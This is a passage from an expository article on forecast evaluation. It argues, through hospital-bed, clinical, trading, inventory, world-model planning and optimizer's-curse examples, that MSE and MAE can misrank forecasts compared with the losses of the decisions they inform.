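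Confidence bands like those in the wind-speed plot are pointwise, meaning that each is designed for a single cut-off, so an evaluator who searches the whole plot for a band that excludes zero has many chances of a false positive. Barendse and Patton (2020), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy in the Presence of a Loss Function Shape Parameter*, test the whole curve at once. They divide the difference by its standard error at every cut-off, take the largest result, and compare it with the largest value from each bootstrap sample.

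In Barendse and Patton's simulations, this worked better than two standard alternatives. A Wald test, which combines the differences at many cut-offs into one statistic, gave false positives up to 50 per cent of the time when the target was 5 per cent. A Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence at each cut-off as the number of cut-offs grows, missed too many real differences. Barendse and Patton also note that excluding losses of no economic interest can make a test more powerful. For example, a hospital that would never open its ward for fewer than 30 beds can exclude cut-offs below 30.

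### When losses for the mean must agree

In some circumstances, a lower MSE is enough to guarantee a lower loss throughout the class. Patton (2014), in *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts*, proves that all losses consistent for the mean rank two forecasters the same way under three conditions:

- One forecaster has all the information that the other has, and some more that matters.
- Both use correct models of the mean, given what they know.
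- Neither model contains error from estimating its parameters.

The proof starts from Savage's formula for these losses, $\phi(Y) - \phi(X) - \phi'(X)(Y - X)$, with $X$ as the forecast and $Y$ as the outcome. If $X$ is the correct mean given the forecaster's information, the last term averages to zero, and the expected loss is

$$E[\phi(Y)] - E[\phi(X)]$$

So the forecaster with the higher $E[\phi(X)]$ has the lower expected loss. Suppose a clinic needs an average of 30 beds in winter weeks and 10 in other weeks, and a week is equally likely to be either. A forecaster who knows the season reports 30 or 10, and one who doesn't always reports 20. Because $\phi$ is convex, $\phi(20)$ is at most the average of $\phi(10)$ and $\phi(30)$, so the better-informed forecaster does at least as well for any such $\phi$. The same argument works whenever the less-informed forecast is the average of the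 better-informed one.

If outcomes are also symmetrically distributed around their mean, the mean and the median are equal, and Patton shows that MAE and MSE must agree as well. This partly explains why the two metrics often give the same ranking, but his conditions are strict, and he shows by example how the ranking can change when each one fails.

He breaks the first condition by giving two forecasters different information. One knows about an influence that raises the outcome by 1 half the time and lowers it by 1 the other half. The other knows about a crisis that occurs 5 per cent of the time and lowers the outcome by 5. Both use their information perfectly. The crisis forecaster has the lower MSE, at 2.00 against 2.19, but the other forecaster does better under losses that give enough extra weight to high cut-offs. Knowing about a rare fall in the outcome is most useful to people whose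 decisions have low cut-offs.

Estimation error can also reverse a ranking. In a simulation of 10,000 periods, one forecast used a correct model with parameters estimated from the latest 100 observations, while another predicted no change. The no-change forecast had the lower MSE, but the correct model did better under losses that weighted the cut-offs unevenly enough. For incorrect models, *Characterizing M-estimators using canonical divergences from information geometry* (2026) gives an example with two constant forecasts of three shares that add up to one. One forecast has the lower squared error, while the other has the lower Kullback–Leibler loss, which is related to the logarithmic loss.

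Real forecasters usually break at least one of the conditions. Patton compared forecasts of US inflation over the coming year from the Survey of Professional Forecasters and the University of Michigan's survey of consumers, using 136 quarters from 1982 to 2016. Forecasts from both surveys averaged about 3.16 per cent, while actual inflation averaged 2.76 per cent. He scored them with two families of losses consistent for the mean. One weights a cut-off $\theta$ in proportion to $\theta^{k-2}$ (for positive $\theta$), and the other in proportion to $e^{a\theta}$. Squared error is the case $k = 2$ in the first family and $a = 0$ in the second.

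The professionals had a slightly lower MSE, but the consumers did better once $k$ exceeded about 3.5 or $a$ exceeded about 0.5. At $k = 3.5$, a decision with a cut-off of 8 per cent inflation counts eight times as much as one with a cut-off of 2 per cent, and at $a = 0.5$ it counts about 20 times as much. So the consumers' forecasts were better only for someone who cared far more about decisions with high cut-offs than about those with low ones.

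The Murphy diagram that Ehm and colleagues drew from nearly the same data is consistent with this. The professionals do better at low cut-offs and the consumers at high ones, perhaps because the consumers' forecasts were more accurate during the higher inflation of the years up to 1992. But the confidence bands include zero at every cut-off, so although the ranking reverses in this sample, the data are too weak to show that consumers would forecast better the next time inflation is high.

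When Patton compared individual professional forecasters, the ranking depended on the loss more for some pairs than for others. In one pair, one forecaster was better when $k$ was below 2.25 or $a$ was below zero, and the other was better above those values. The ranking switches so close to squared error that comparing the two by MSE is of little use to anyone with a different loss. In another pair, the same forecaster was better at every value Patton tried, from 1.1 to 4 for $k$ and from −1 to 1 for $a$. This is good evidence that the ranking is robust, although only a Murphy diagram would cover the whole class of losses.

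### Reporting a ranking that fails

When the curves cross, the choice of method depends on the utility function, and picking a single winner would hide this. *Murphy Diagrams* (2017) warns that such a result may be unwelcome to someone who has to make a decision, so the evaluator should explain which users should choose which method. For the bed data, the evaluator could report that A did better for cut-offs from 42 to 50 beds and B did better in five narrower ranges. For a hospital that adjusts its staffing in small steps and finds errors in either direction equally bad, A was better if one error of eight beds is worse than five errors of two beds. The evaluator should add that five weeks are too few to expect the same pattern next year.

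Curves can cross by chance, so the evaluator should test the whole curve twice, once with the hypothesis that A is at least as good as B everywhere and once with the hypothesis that B is at least as good as A everywhere. If both hypotheses are rejected, there is evidence that different users should choose different methods. If neither is rejected, more data may settle the question, and until then users can reasonably choose on cost or convenience. If only the hypothesis about B is rejected, the results are consistent with A being at least as good for every user in the class.

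Averaging several metrics can hide the fact that one method is clearly best under the user's own loss, as Patton points out. He recommends that whoever requests forecasts announce a single loss in advance, so that forecasters can fit their models to it. Ehm and colleagues agree for cases where forecasters are paid or compete for a prize, but they note that a national weather centre serves many users whose costs are unknown or confidential. Such a centre should find it more useful to publish the Murphy diagram than to announce one loss, because users who know their own cut-offs can look up which method would have worked better for them.

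## Known cut-offs and unequal costs of error

Many users have a single, known cut-off, so an average over other people's cut-offs is of little use to them. Suppose the hospital's only choice is whether to open its spare ward and, as before, opening it is worth 0.6 for each bed needed above the cut-off. The table shows the results for the bed data at three cut-offs.

| Cut-off in beds | Week in which A errs | Week in which B errs | Average loss of A | Average loss of B |
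|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | none | none | 0 | 0 |
| 31 | 3 | none | 0.12 | 0 |
| 45 | none | 5 | 0 | 0.6 |

The errors are the same in every row, so no summary of the errors alone, including MAE and MSE, could identify the right method each time. An evaluator who knows the cut-off can score the decisions directly instead.

### Manski's criticism of squared error in medicine

Clinical researchers regularly report the MSE of predicted probabilities of illness. In his 2026 critique, Manski objects that this measure is disconnected from the aim of choosing the best care. He considers the clinician described in the first section, who must choose between surveillance and aggressive treatment. For a woman at risk of breast cancer, surveillance may mean regular mammograms, and aggressive treatment may mean preventive drugs or a mastectomy.

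Let $p$ be the probability that the patient falls ill. In one version of the model, treatment does not change $p$ but makes the illness less severe. Suppose the patient's welfare takes these invented values:

| | Stays healthy | Falls ill |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | 100 | 40 |
| Treatment | 95 | 85 |

Treating a patient who would have stayed healthy does harm of $c = 5$. Treating one who falls ill does good of $b = 45$. The expected gain from treatment is therefore

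$$p\,b - (1 - p)\,c = (b + c)(p - p^*) \qquad \text{where} \qquad p^* = \frac{c}{b + c}$$

The gain is positive when $p$ is above the cut-off $p^*$, which here is 5/50, or 10 per cent. A wrong choice loses $b + c$ times the distance between the true probability and the cut-off. If the clinician treats a patient whose true risk is 4 per cent, the patient loses 50 × 0.06 = 3.

In another version, treatment always prevents the illness, so every treated patient has a welfare of 95. The expected gain from treatment is then $95 - 40p - 100(1 - p) = 60p - 5$, and the cut-off falls to 5/60, or about 8 per cent.

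The cut-off is reliable only if the welfare values used to set it are. Manski points out that trials of blood thinners usually have stroke as the main outcome and major bleeding as a secondary one. A clinician who left bleeding out of the welfare values would set the cut-off too low and treat too many patients.

For a patient whose true risk is above the cut-off, an overestimate never changes the treatment, however large. An underestimate changes the treatment only if the estimated risk falls below the cut-off. MSE weights both kinds of error by size alone. Manski concludes that a small MSE suggests little harm to patients, but that a large MSE does not show harm.

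Suppose half the patients have a true risk of 5 per cent and the other half 40 per cent. A rough model estimates these risks at 8 and 70 per cent, and a close model estimates them at 11 and 40 per cent. The rough model's MSE is 0.0455, about 25 times the close model's 0.0018. But with a cut-off of 10 per cent, the rough model leads to the right care for everyone, while the close model leads the clinician to treat all the low-risk patients. Each of them loses 2.5, for an average loss of 1.25 across all patients.

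The reassuring half of Manski's conclusion depends on the stakes. By the two-action bound from an earlier section, the average loss is at most $b + c$ times MAE, and so at most $b + c$ times RMSE. For the close model, the RMSE bound on average loss is 2.1. To guarantee an average loss of no more than 0.5, a model would need an RMSE of at most one percentage point, or a tenth of a point if the stakes were ten times as high.

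### Scoring the decisions directly

Nobody observes a patient's true risk, so in practice researchers compare predictions with who fell ill. They can still calculate the loss. Let $\pi$ be the share of patients who fall ill, $T$ the share of those patients whom the model places above the cut-off, and $H$ the share of healthy patients whom it also places above the cut-off. Compared with treating exactly the patients who will fall ill, the average loss is

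$$b\,\pi\,(1 - T) + c\,(1 - \pi)\,H$$

Clinical researchers often plot $T$ against $H$ for every possible cut-off and report the area under the curve. Manski says he knows of no use of this curve that coherently informs clinical decisions. He is right to object to the area, because it includes cut-offs that no clinician would use. But a clinician can apply the formula with only $\pi$, $b$, $c$ and the point on the curve at the cut-off they use, so a study that reports this point does help with the decision.

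The same calculation works for turbine maintenance, which needs an hour with almost no wind. In *Evaluation of Wind Power Forecasts*, Messner, Pinson and colleagues compared two ways of predicting such hours at an Australian wind farm. One was a statistical model of power output they fitted to minimise absolute error. The other predicted a calm hour whenever a weather forecast gave a wind speed below 3 metres per second.

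| Method | Calm hours predicted | Calm hours missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical model | 1 | 593 | 3 |
| Weather forecast | 206 | 388 | 305 |

The statistical model was right in 6,193 of 6,789 hours and the weather forecast in 6,096, but the model did better only because it almost never predicted a calm hour. Messner and colleagues consider it of little value for planning maintenance, though an operator who pays heavily for each wasted trip might disagree. The weather forecast misses 205 fewer calm hours but gives 302 more false alarms, so it is better only if a missed hour costs more than about 1.5 times as much as a false alarm.

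### Many cases near the cut-off

Manski's argument might suggest that most errors are harmless, but an earlier section showed that this depends on how many cases lie near the cut-off. Suppose a model's estimate is off by $e$. It leads to the wrong treatment if the patient's true risk is within $|e|$ of the cut-off, on the side from which the error crosses it. Let $f$ be the density of true risks around the cut-off, so that a share $f|e|$ of patients lie in this band. They lose $(b + c)|e|/2$ each on average. If the errors are about the same size at every level of risk, then

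$$\text{average loss} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,(b + c)\,f \times \text{MSE}$$

This is the quadratic pattern from the section on absolute error, and it holds only if true risks are spread evenly over a band as wide as the errors. Suppose the RMSE is three percentage points. If 2 per cent of patients fall within each percentage point around the cut-off, $f$ is 2 and the average loss is 0.045. In a specialist clinic that sees mostly borderline patients, the share might be 10 per cent, and the same MSE would give an average loss of 0.225.

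The assumption about the errors is the weak point. The rough model made its largest error at 40 per cent, far from the cut-off, so its overall MSE was a poor guide to its errors near the cut-off, where they mattered.

The two treatments are almost equally good near the cut-off, so many patients there may receive the wrong one, but each loses little. If every wrong decision instead causes the same loss, the average loss under the same assumptions is that fixed loss times $f$ times MAE.

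Manski also assumes that the clinician knows the patient's welfare, but two women with the same risk may feel very differently about a mastectomy. If the cut-off could be anywhere from 5 to 20 per cent, with stakes of 50 throughout, the rough model's estimate of 8 per cent for a true risk of 5 per cent leads to the wrong decision for some patients. Its average loss rises from 0 to 0.075, compared with 0.30 for the close model. Averaging over cut-offs makes sense again, but only over the plausible ones. The rough model's error at 40 per cent is still harmless, and MSE still ranks the two models the wrong way round.

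### Interest-rate forecasts and trading profits

A trader's cut-off is the market price, which changes from day to day but which the trader always knows. A trader who expects the price to end up above the current market price buys a contract, and one who expects it to end up below sells one. A trader who sells one contract before the price rises by $d$ loses $d$, where buying would have gained $d$, so the decision loss is $2d$.

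The Economics Network's *Directional Forecasting, Forecasting Accuracy and Making Profits* gives an extreme example. A variable rises by 0.5 every period. One forecaster always predicts a fall of 0.5, and another always predicts a rise of 100.5. The first has an MSE of 1 and the second has an MSE of 10,000, but a trader who needs only the direction should follow the second.

Leitch and Tanner (1991), in *Economic Forecast Evaluation*, used this kind of argument to explain why firms pay for professional forecasts when a naive model often does about as well by MAE and RMSE. According to Chan (2002), in *Survey vs Market Expectations of Treasury Bill Yields*, Leitch and Tanner examined seven systems for forecasting the three-month US Treasury bill rate up to nine months ahead, from 1982 to 1987. These included a professional service, the rates implied by futures prices, a statistical model and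 a forecast of no change.

They then calculated the profit from trading futures on each forecast under four rules. The simplest was to sell if the forecast had rates rising and buy if it had them falling, since the price of these futures falls when rates rise. Other rules compared the forecast with the rate the market expected. Profit correlated strongly with the share of correctly predicted directions but not significantly with RMSE.

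This evidence is weaker than it sounds. With seven systems, a correlation at any one horizon must exceed about 0.75 to be significant at the 5 per cent level, so a moderate relationship could easily have gone undetected. The no-change forecast also complicates the comparison, because its errors can be small even though it gives a trader no reason to buy or sell. Chan reports that Batchelor (1993, 1998) found significant positive correlations between rankings by RMSE and by profit, except in the period before the forecasts' release. Batchelor suggested that Leitch and Tanner had studied too few forecasts and that including the no-change forecast and a consensus of forecasters had affected their result.

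Chan's own findings are closer to Leitch and Tanner's. The average forecast from a survey of financial analysts had larger errors than a forecast of no change, but trading on the survey forecast was profitable, particularly at longer horizons.

Dorfman and McIntosh (1997), in *Economic Criteria for Evaluating Commodity Price Forecasts*, tested whether MSE helps a trader decide which forecasts to follow. They used three sources of hog-price forecasts over 64 quarters: an economic model, a time-series model and a pair of university experts. Each quarter, a simulated trader followed the source with the best record over the past four quarters and traded one contract. The trader earned an average of $341 a quarter when judging the record by MSE and $669 when judging it by past profit. When judging it by certainty equivalent, which subtracts a penalty for risk from expected profit, the trader earned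 between $669 and $911, depending on the size of the penalty.

Dorfman and McIntosh call MSE far inferior for this purpose. But the profits had a standard deviation of at least $2,000, which gives each average a standard error of about $250 or more. The $328 gap between judging by MSE and judging by past profit could therefore be due to chance.

In a larger comparison, *Do return prediction models add economic value?* (Cenesizoglu and Timmermann, 2012) examined many models for predicting stock returns. Models often had a higher MSE than a constant forecast but still improved an investor's portfolio. A lower MSE generally went with greater economic value, but it explained only a small part of the differences in value among models.

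### When a missing bed costs more than a spare one

A hospital that can adjust its staffing bed by bed has no single cut-off, but the direction of an error may still matter. Suppose a missing bed costs 4 and a spare bed costs 1. Over the five weeks, method A leaves the hospital with six spare beds and four missing ones, at an average cost of 4.4 a week. Method B leaves it eight beds short, at an average cost of 6.4. Reversing the two costs changes the averages to 5.6 for A and 1.6 for B, but leaves each method's MAE and MSE unchanged.

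With unequal costs, the best report is a quantile, as an earlier section noted. To find which one, let $m$ be the cost of a missing bed and $s$ the cost of a spare one. Staffing one more bed costs $s$ if the need turns out to be no more than the present level, and saves $m$ if it turns out to be higher. At the best level $x$, these balance:

$$s\,P(Y \le x) = m\,P(Y > x) \quad \Rightarrow \quad P(Y \le x) = \frac{m}{m + s}$$

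With $m = 4$ and $s = 1$, the best report is the 80th percentile, the number of beds that will be enough four times out of five. Operations researchers call this kind of choice the newsvendor problem, after a newspaper seller who must order copies before knowing how many people will want one.

Suppose the number of beds needed is normally distributed with a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 10. The table compares two reports based on this distribution.

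| Report | Expected absolute error | Expected squared error | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 (mean and median) | 8.0 | 100 | 19.9 |
| 38.4 (80th percentile) | 10.6 | 171 | 14.0 |

Reporting 30 gives the lowest possible MAE and MSE. Yet a hospital that staffs 30 beds pays over 40 per cent more than one that staffs 38.4, because it runs short half the time. A method can therefore have the lowest error on both measures and still cost more to follow than another.

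Messner and colleagues show the same effect with real data. They fitted three models of power output to 10,000 hours of data from the wind farm and tested them on the next 6,789. All three used the same wind forecasts and differed only in the loss they were fitted to minimise. One of these losses weights each unit of overestimated power 7/3 times as heavily as a unit of underestimated power, so the best report under it is the 30th percentile. The figures are percentages of the wind farm's capacity.

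| Loss minimised in fitting | MSE | MAE | Loss with unequal costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 3.46 | 14.27 | 7.27 |
| Absolute error | 3.46 | 13.54 | 6.61 |
| Unequal costs | 4.63 | 15.29 | 5.67 |

The model fitted with unequal costs has the worst MSE and MAE, but an operator with those costs would lose 22 per cent less with it than with the model fitted to squared error. Messner and colleagues say that almost no costs in wind power grow with the square of the error. They say costs are far more often proportional to the error, perhaps at different rates for forecasts that are too high and too low, or depend on a threshold. For example, some electricity markets charge different prices for promising too much power and promising too little.

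### Adding a safety margin

Most hospitals with expensive shortages would add a margin to the forecast number of beds, and this can change the comparison between A and B. When a missing bed costs 4 and a spare one costs 1, adding two beds to each of A's estimates cuts its average cost from 4.4 to 2.4. No constant margin gets B's average cost below 6.4, because each extra bed saves at most 4 in week five and adds 1 in each of the other four weeks.

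With the prices reversed, subtracting two beds from each of A's estimates cuts its cost from 5.6 to 1.6, the same as B's. A's apparent disadvantage at those prices came entirely from acting on its estimates without adjustment. (These margins fit the same five weeks on which they are tested, so a hospital should expect smaller savings in later weeks.)

A more general result holds when a method's errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the user adds the best margin, the expected cost is

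$$(m + s)\,\varphi(z)\,\sigma$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $z$ is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability $m/(m + s)$. Only $\sigma$ depends on the method, so the method with the smaller standard deviation is cheaper whatever the two prices are. If neither method is biased, MSE picks the right one. Unequal costs are therefore much more of a problem for MSE when users take estimates at face value, or when one method's errors are more skewed than the other's.

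### Costs that grow faster on one side

The cost per missing bed may also rise as the shortage grows, while each spare bed costs about the same as the last. Linear-exponential loss, which Hal Varian proposed in 1975 for property valuations, describes this pattern:

$$L(x, y) = e^{k(x - y)} - k(x - y) - 1$$

If $k$ is negative, the loss grows exponentially with the size of an underestimate but almost linearly with the size of a large overestimate. If $k$ is positive, the reverse is true. For small errors, the loss is close to $k^2(x - y)^2/2$, so it behaves like squared error.

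With $k = -0.25$, a shortage of eight beds has a loss of 4.39 and a surplus of eight has a loss of 1.14. At two beds the losses are 0.15 and 0.11, so the direction matters much less. In the bed data, the average loss is 0.12 for A and 0.88 for B. With $k = 0.25$, it is 0.13 for A and 0.23 for B. B was better when a spare bed was given four times the weight of a missing one, but A is better for both values of $k$ because this loss gives little weight to A's small errors.

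To find the best report, set the slope of the expected loss to zero:

$$e^{kx}\,E\left[e^{-kY}\right] = 1 \quad \Rightarrow \quad x = -\frac{1}{k}\ln E\left[e^{-kY}\right]$$

For a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, this is $\mu - k\sigma^2/2$. With $k = -0.25$, the hospital should add two beds to the mean if the standard deviation is four beds, and eight if it is eight. Doubling the standard deviation thus quadruples the margin, whereas under the four-to-one prices it would only double the margin, from 3.4 beds to 6.7. A user with linear-exponential loss therefore depends heavily on the method's estimate of its uncertainty, which the MSE of its means does not measure.

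If that estimate is right and the user adds the best margin, the expected loss is $k^2\sigma^2/2$. This is proportional to the variance, so MSE again ranks unbiased methods with normal errors correctly. A user who staffs for the mean instead has an expected loss of $e^{k^2\sigma^2/2} - 1$. When the standard deviation is eight beds, this loss is 6.4, compared with 2 for a user who adds the best margin.

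### Evidence from stock control

Shops and warehouses often lose more from a missing item than from a spare one, so researchers have used stock control to test how forecast errors relate to costs. *Beyond Accuracy* (Marik, Saha and Chatterjee, 2026) compared seven methods of forecasting daily sales in one food department of Walmart's Californian stores. In the simulation, each order equalled the forecast, a spare unit cost 1 and a missing unit cost 2, 5 or 10. The table shows two neural networks, LSTM and Temporal CNN, and a naive method that repeats the previous day's sales.

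| Method | MAE | Cost, missing unit at 2 | Cost, missing unit at 5 | Cost, missing unit at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 1.243 | 1.858 | 3.704 | 6.781 |
| Temporal CNN | 1.293 | 1.888 | 3.674 | 6.652 |
| Naive | 1.505 | 2.259 | 4.521 | 8.291 |

LSTM had the lowest MAE and RMSE of all seven methods, but Temporal CNN was cheaper when each missing unit cost 5 or 10. The costs imply that LSTM left an average of 0.63 units spare and 0.62 missing, compared with 0.70 spare and 0.60 missing for Temporal CNN. Temporal CNN is therefore the better choice once a missing unit costs more than about 3.5 times as much as a spare one.

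Choosing by MAE would have done little harm here. LSTM never cost over 2 per cent more than the cheapest method, while the naive method cost at least 22 per cent more. Changing the ordering rule might have saved more than changing the method. When a missing unit costs 10, the best order is the 91st percentile of demand, but the simulated shops ordered the point forecast. Even with Temporal CNN, they met only 63 per cent of demand.

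In *Forecast accuracy and inventory performance*, Theodorou, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2025) ran more detailed simulations on data from the same competition, using quantile forecasts. Accuracy mattered more when the cost of holding stock was similar to or higher than the cost of lost sales. When lost sales cost more, the most accurate method was not always the best, especially for products that sell only occasionally.

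Demand for spare parts is an extreme case of occasional demand. Fukuhara, Alabdallah and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Forecast Accuracy and Inventory KPIs*, simulated demand for truck parts in 48 scenarios and passed seven methods' forecasts to the same stock-control program. XGBoost, a machine-learning method, had an MAE of 0.43 and a total cost of 820,000. Croston's method, which forecasts the size of orders and the gaps between them separately, had a higher MAE of 0.52 but the lowest cost, at 740,000. Within scenarios, the correlation between error and cost averaged −0.16 for MAE and −0.06 for RMSE, so methods with lower errors, if anything, cost slightly more. But low error was compatible with low cost, since Random Forest had a total cost of only 750,000 with the same MAE as XGBoost.

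Chin, Cheng and Gunawan (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Service*, found a clearer conflict in real data. They tested 38 methods on 20,330 orders to a spare-parts supplier, counting an order as filled only if every part in it was available. The methods' ranking by accuracy, based on a scaled absolute error, had a correlation of −0.555 with their ranking by share of orders filled, so the more accurate methods tended to fill fewer orders.

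The direction of the errors helps explain this. A given part had no orders in 70 per cent of the months, so a method could get a low absolute error by forecasting little demand. Chin and colleagues showed this effect with TimesFM, a pretrained forecasting model, on 500 parts. Cutting all its forecasts by a quarter reduced its scaled error from 0.945 to 0.859 but also lowered their measure of service from 0.636 to 0.585. Raising the forecasts by 39 per cent, which roughly removed the bias, increased service to 0.677 but required 76 per cent more stock.

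However, better service can cost more if it requires more stock. In the main test, TimesFM filled 54 per cent of orders with 0.37 times as much stock as a naive method. ADIDA, an older method and the best performer in the published comparison of stock and service, filled 91 per cent with 1.49 times as much stock as the naive method. Some of the conflict between accuracy and service therefore reflects how much stock each method led the company to hold. A company with expensive storage and patient customers might prefer TimesFM.

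Chin and colleagues had also applied the same safety factor to every method. When they gave each method the factor that minimised its own cost, the correlation weakened to −0.28 and was no longer significant ($p = 0.09$). When they instead chose each factor to maximise service, the correlation was −0.38 and still significant. On retail data, where months without sales were rare, the correlation with a related measure of service was positive, at 0.36. To compare methods for stock control, an evaluator should therefore fit a separate safety factor for each method on earlier data, then measure the total cost of stock and shortages on later data.

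## Choosing the best of several options

Someone choosing the best of several options only needs to know which one is best. An error that raises every estimate equally does not change the choice, but a small error in one estimate can. Suppose a health authority can build a clinic at one of three sites and has two methods of estimating each site's benefit.

| | True benefit | Method E | Method F |
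|---|---|---|---|
| North | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| East | 11 | 21 | 12.5 |
| South | 12 | 22 | 11 |
| **MAE** | | **10** | **0.83** |
| **MSE** | | **100** | **1.08** |
| Site chosen | | South | East |
| Decision loss | | 0 | 1 |

Method F is far more accurate by both metrics, but it leads the authority to the second-best site. Method E overstates every benefit by 10 and leads to the best one.

### Shared and differing errors

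Let $e_i = x_i - y_i$ be the error for option $i$, $c$ the option that the user chooses and $b$ the best option. The user chose $c$ because $x_c \ge x_b$. Writing each estimate as the true value plus the error gives $y_c + e_c \ge y_b + e_b$, so

$$y_b - y_c \le e_c - e_b$$

The left side is the decision loss. Adding the same number to every error leaves the right side unchanged, so an error that all the options share cannot add to the loss. For method F, the limit is 1.5 − (−1) = 2.5 and the actual loss is 1.

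MSE counts both kinds of error. If $\bar{e}$ is the average error over $n$ options, then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i e_i^2 = \bar{e}^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (e_i - \bar{e})^2$$

The term $\bar{e}^2$ is the shared part and the other term is the differing part. All of method E's MSE of 100 is shared. Method F's MSE of 1.083 consists of a shared part of 0.028 and a differing part of 1.056, so nearly all of its small error can affect the choice.

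If $D$ is the differing part, the decision loss is at most $\sqrt{2nD}$, which is 2.52 for method F. This limit grows with the number of options because the average error can be small even when one option's error is large. Suppose a method is exactly right about 99 of 100 sites but overestimates the other by 10. Its MAE is 0.1 and its MSE is 1, but the authority will pick the overestimated site unless another site is more than 10 better.

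A shared error cancels only if every option's estimate contains it. Suppose the authority could instead spend the money on a vaccination programme with a known benefit of 15. Method E's estimate of 22 for South would lead it to build the clinic and lose 3, while method F's highest estimate of 12.5 would lead it to choose the vaccines. The authority is now comparing the estimates with a known benefit, so their level matters as well as their order.

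### Errors in learned world models

A world model is a program that predicts the results of actions. A planner uses it to test many sequences of actions and picks those whose predicted outcomes are closest to a goal. In *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, Min, Li and colleagues (2026) split the MSE of such models into the same two parts. They tested four families of models on four simulated tasks, such as moving a block or a jointed arm to a target position. For each task, they compared 300 sequences of actions from each of 256 starting positions.

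The shared part of the error was larger in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and task. Min and colleagues used the true outcomes to remove one part of the error at a time. In six combinations, removing only the differing part gave a better ranking of the actions and a better top 30 than removing only the shared part, even though it left a higher MSE. For one model on the arm task, the correlation between predicted and true rankings was 0.29 higher. The other ten combinations were inconclusive on at least one of the three comparisons, and none of the 16 gave clear evidence in the other direction.

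In a study of another model, however, removing the shared part of the error led to better actions on two tasks. This can happen because the planner scores each outcome by its squared distance from the goal, so an error shared by all the predicted positions can change which action scores best. Suppose one action ends 1 metre past the target and another ends 2 metres short. A model that predicts both positions 1 metre too far forward puts them 2 metres past and 1 metre short, so the planner picks the second action, which actually ends farther from the target.

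Accurate predictions are also of little use if the planner's score is wrong. On the block-moving task Cube, Min and colleagues had the planner score actions using their actual outcomes instead of predicted ones. The resulting ranking still had almost no correlation with the outcomes' physical distance from the goal.

These experiments altered the predictions by hand. Min and colleagues also ran 72 training runs to see what happens when training reduces MSE. In one comparison on a block-pushing task, the part of the error shared across actions fell by 0.046 at 20 steps ahead, while the part that differs between actions rose by 0.005, so total MSE improved. The estimated decision loss fell slightly, with an interval that included zero. No comparison showed both a confirmed fall in MSE and a confirmed rise in decision loss.

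A preregistered replication compared two groups of training objectives on 2,048 new starting positions. It reproduced the predicted difference in the differing errors 20 steps ahead, contradicted the prediction for five steps ahead, and did not settle which group had the lower decision loss. The clearest reversal came when Min and colleagues deliberately removed the component that keeps a model's internal encodings spread out. The model's MSE fell about 10,000-fold, but its success rate fell on every task. When a model encodes all situations almost identically, the next encoding is easy to predict, but the planner cannot tell good actions from bad ones. The evidence shows that MSE can be a poor guide to which errors matter, but it does not show that ordinary training for lower MSE makes planning worse.

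### The optimizer's curse

So far the errors have been fixed numbers. If they are random, the option with the highest estimate tends to have a positive error. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. It occurs even when every estimate is unbiased, meaning equal to the true value on average.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short version of the proof. With $c$ as the chosen option and $b$ as the best one,

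$$x_c - y_c \ \ge\ x_c - y_b \ \ge\ x_b - y_b$$

The left inequality holds because no option is truly better than $b$, and the right one holds because no option has a higher estimate than $c$. The last term averages zero because the estimate of $b$ is unbiased, so the average of $x_c - y_c$, the amount by which the user overestimates the chosen option, cannot be negative.

If several options are equally good and the errors are independent and normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the highest estimate is too high by an average of 0.56 with two options, 0.85 with three and 1.54 with ten. Shared errors reduce this overestimate. For example, suppose two options are equally good and each estimate is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high three times out of four, so the highest is too high by 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 on average.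 If the two errors are always equal, the highest estimate is too low as often as it is too high, so the average overestimate is zero.

The curse also weakens when the options differ more. Smith and Winkler (2007) give figures for three options with evenly spaced true values. These figures come from their correction to the original paper, in which a simulation error had made most of the overestimates look too small. The last column of the table shows the average decision loss in the same set-up.

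| Gap between neighbouring options | Chance of choosing the best | Average overestimate of the chosen option | Average decision loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 50% | 0.78 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 | 0.16 |

The errors have the same distribution in every row, so the expected MSE is always 1 and the expected MAE is always about 0.80. But as the gap between the options grows, the decision loss rises from zero to 0.32 and then falls. It starts at zero because no choice is wrong when the options are equally good, and it eventually falls because wrong choices become rare, even though each one would cause a larger loss. An evaluator therefore needs to know how far apart the options are as well as how large the errors are.

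The average error over all options also does not show how inaccurate the chosen option's estimate is. With ten equally good options, the MSE over all ten is 1, but the MSE of the highest estimate is about 2.7. The average includes nine options the user never takes. An authority that budgets for the estimated benefits of its chosen clinic would be disappointed, even if a validation study had correctly found the estimates unbiased.

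A large overestimate does not always mean a bad decision. In the row with a gap of zero, the overestimate is at its largest and the decision loss is zero. *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a statistician's blog post, likewise locates the problem in the naive estimate of value, not in the choice itself. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, give the exact relation:

$$(x_c - y_c) - (x_c - y_b) = y_b - y_c$$

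The decision loss equals the overestimate of the chosen option minus the amount by which that option's estimated value exceeds the best option's true value. Lowering the estimate reduces both amounts equally, so it reduces the decision loss only if it changes which option the user chooses.

### Correcting the estimates

The 2006 paper proposed a Bayesian correction, which treats each estimate as noisy evidence and combines it with a prior distribution for the true values. If the prior is normal with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\tau$, and the error in estimate $i$ is normal with standard deviation $s_i$, the corrected estimate is

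$$v_i = \alpha_i x_i + (1 - \alpha_i)\,m \qquad \text{where} \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s_i^2}$$

The formula moves noisier estimates further towards the prior mean. If the prior and the error distribution are right, $v_i$ is the expected true value of option $i$ given all the estimates. The choice depends only on those estimates, so it adds no information about the errors, and the chosen option $c$ is worth $v_c$ on average.

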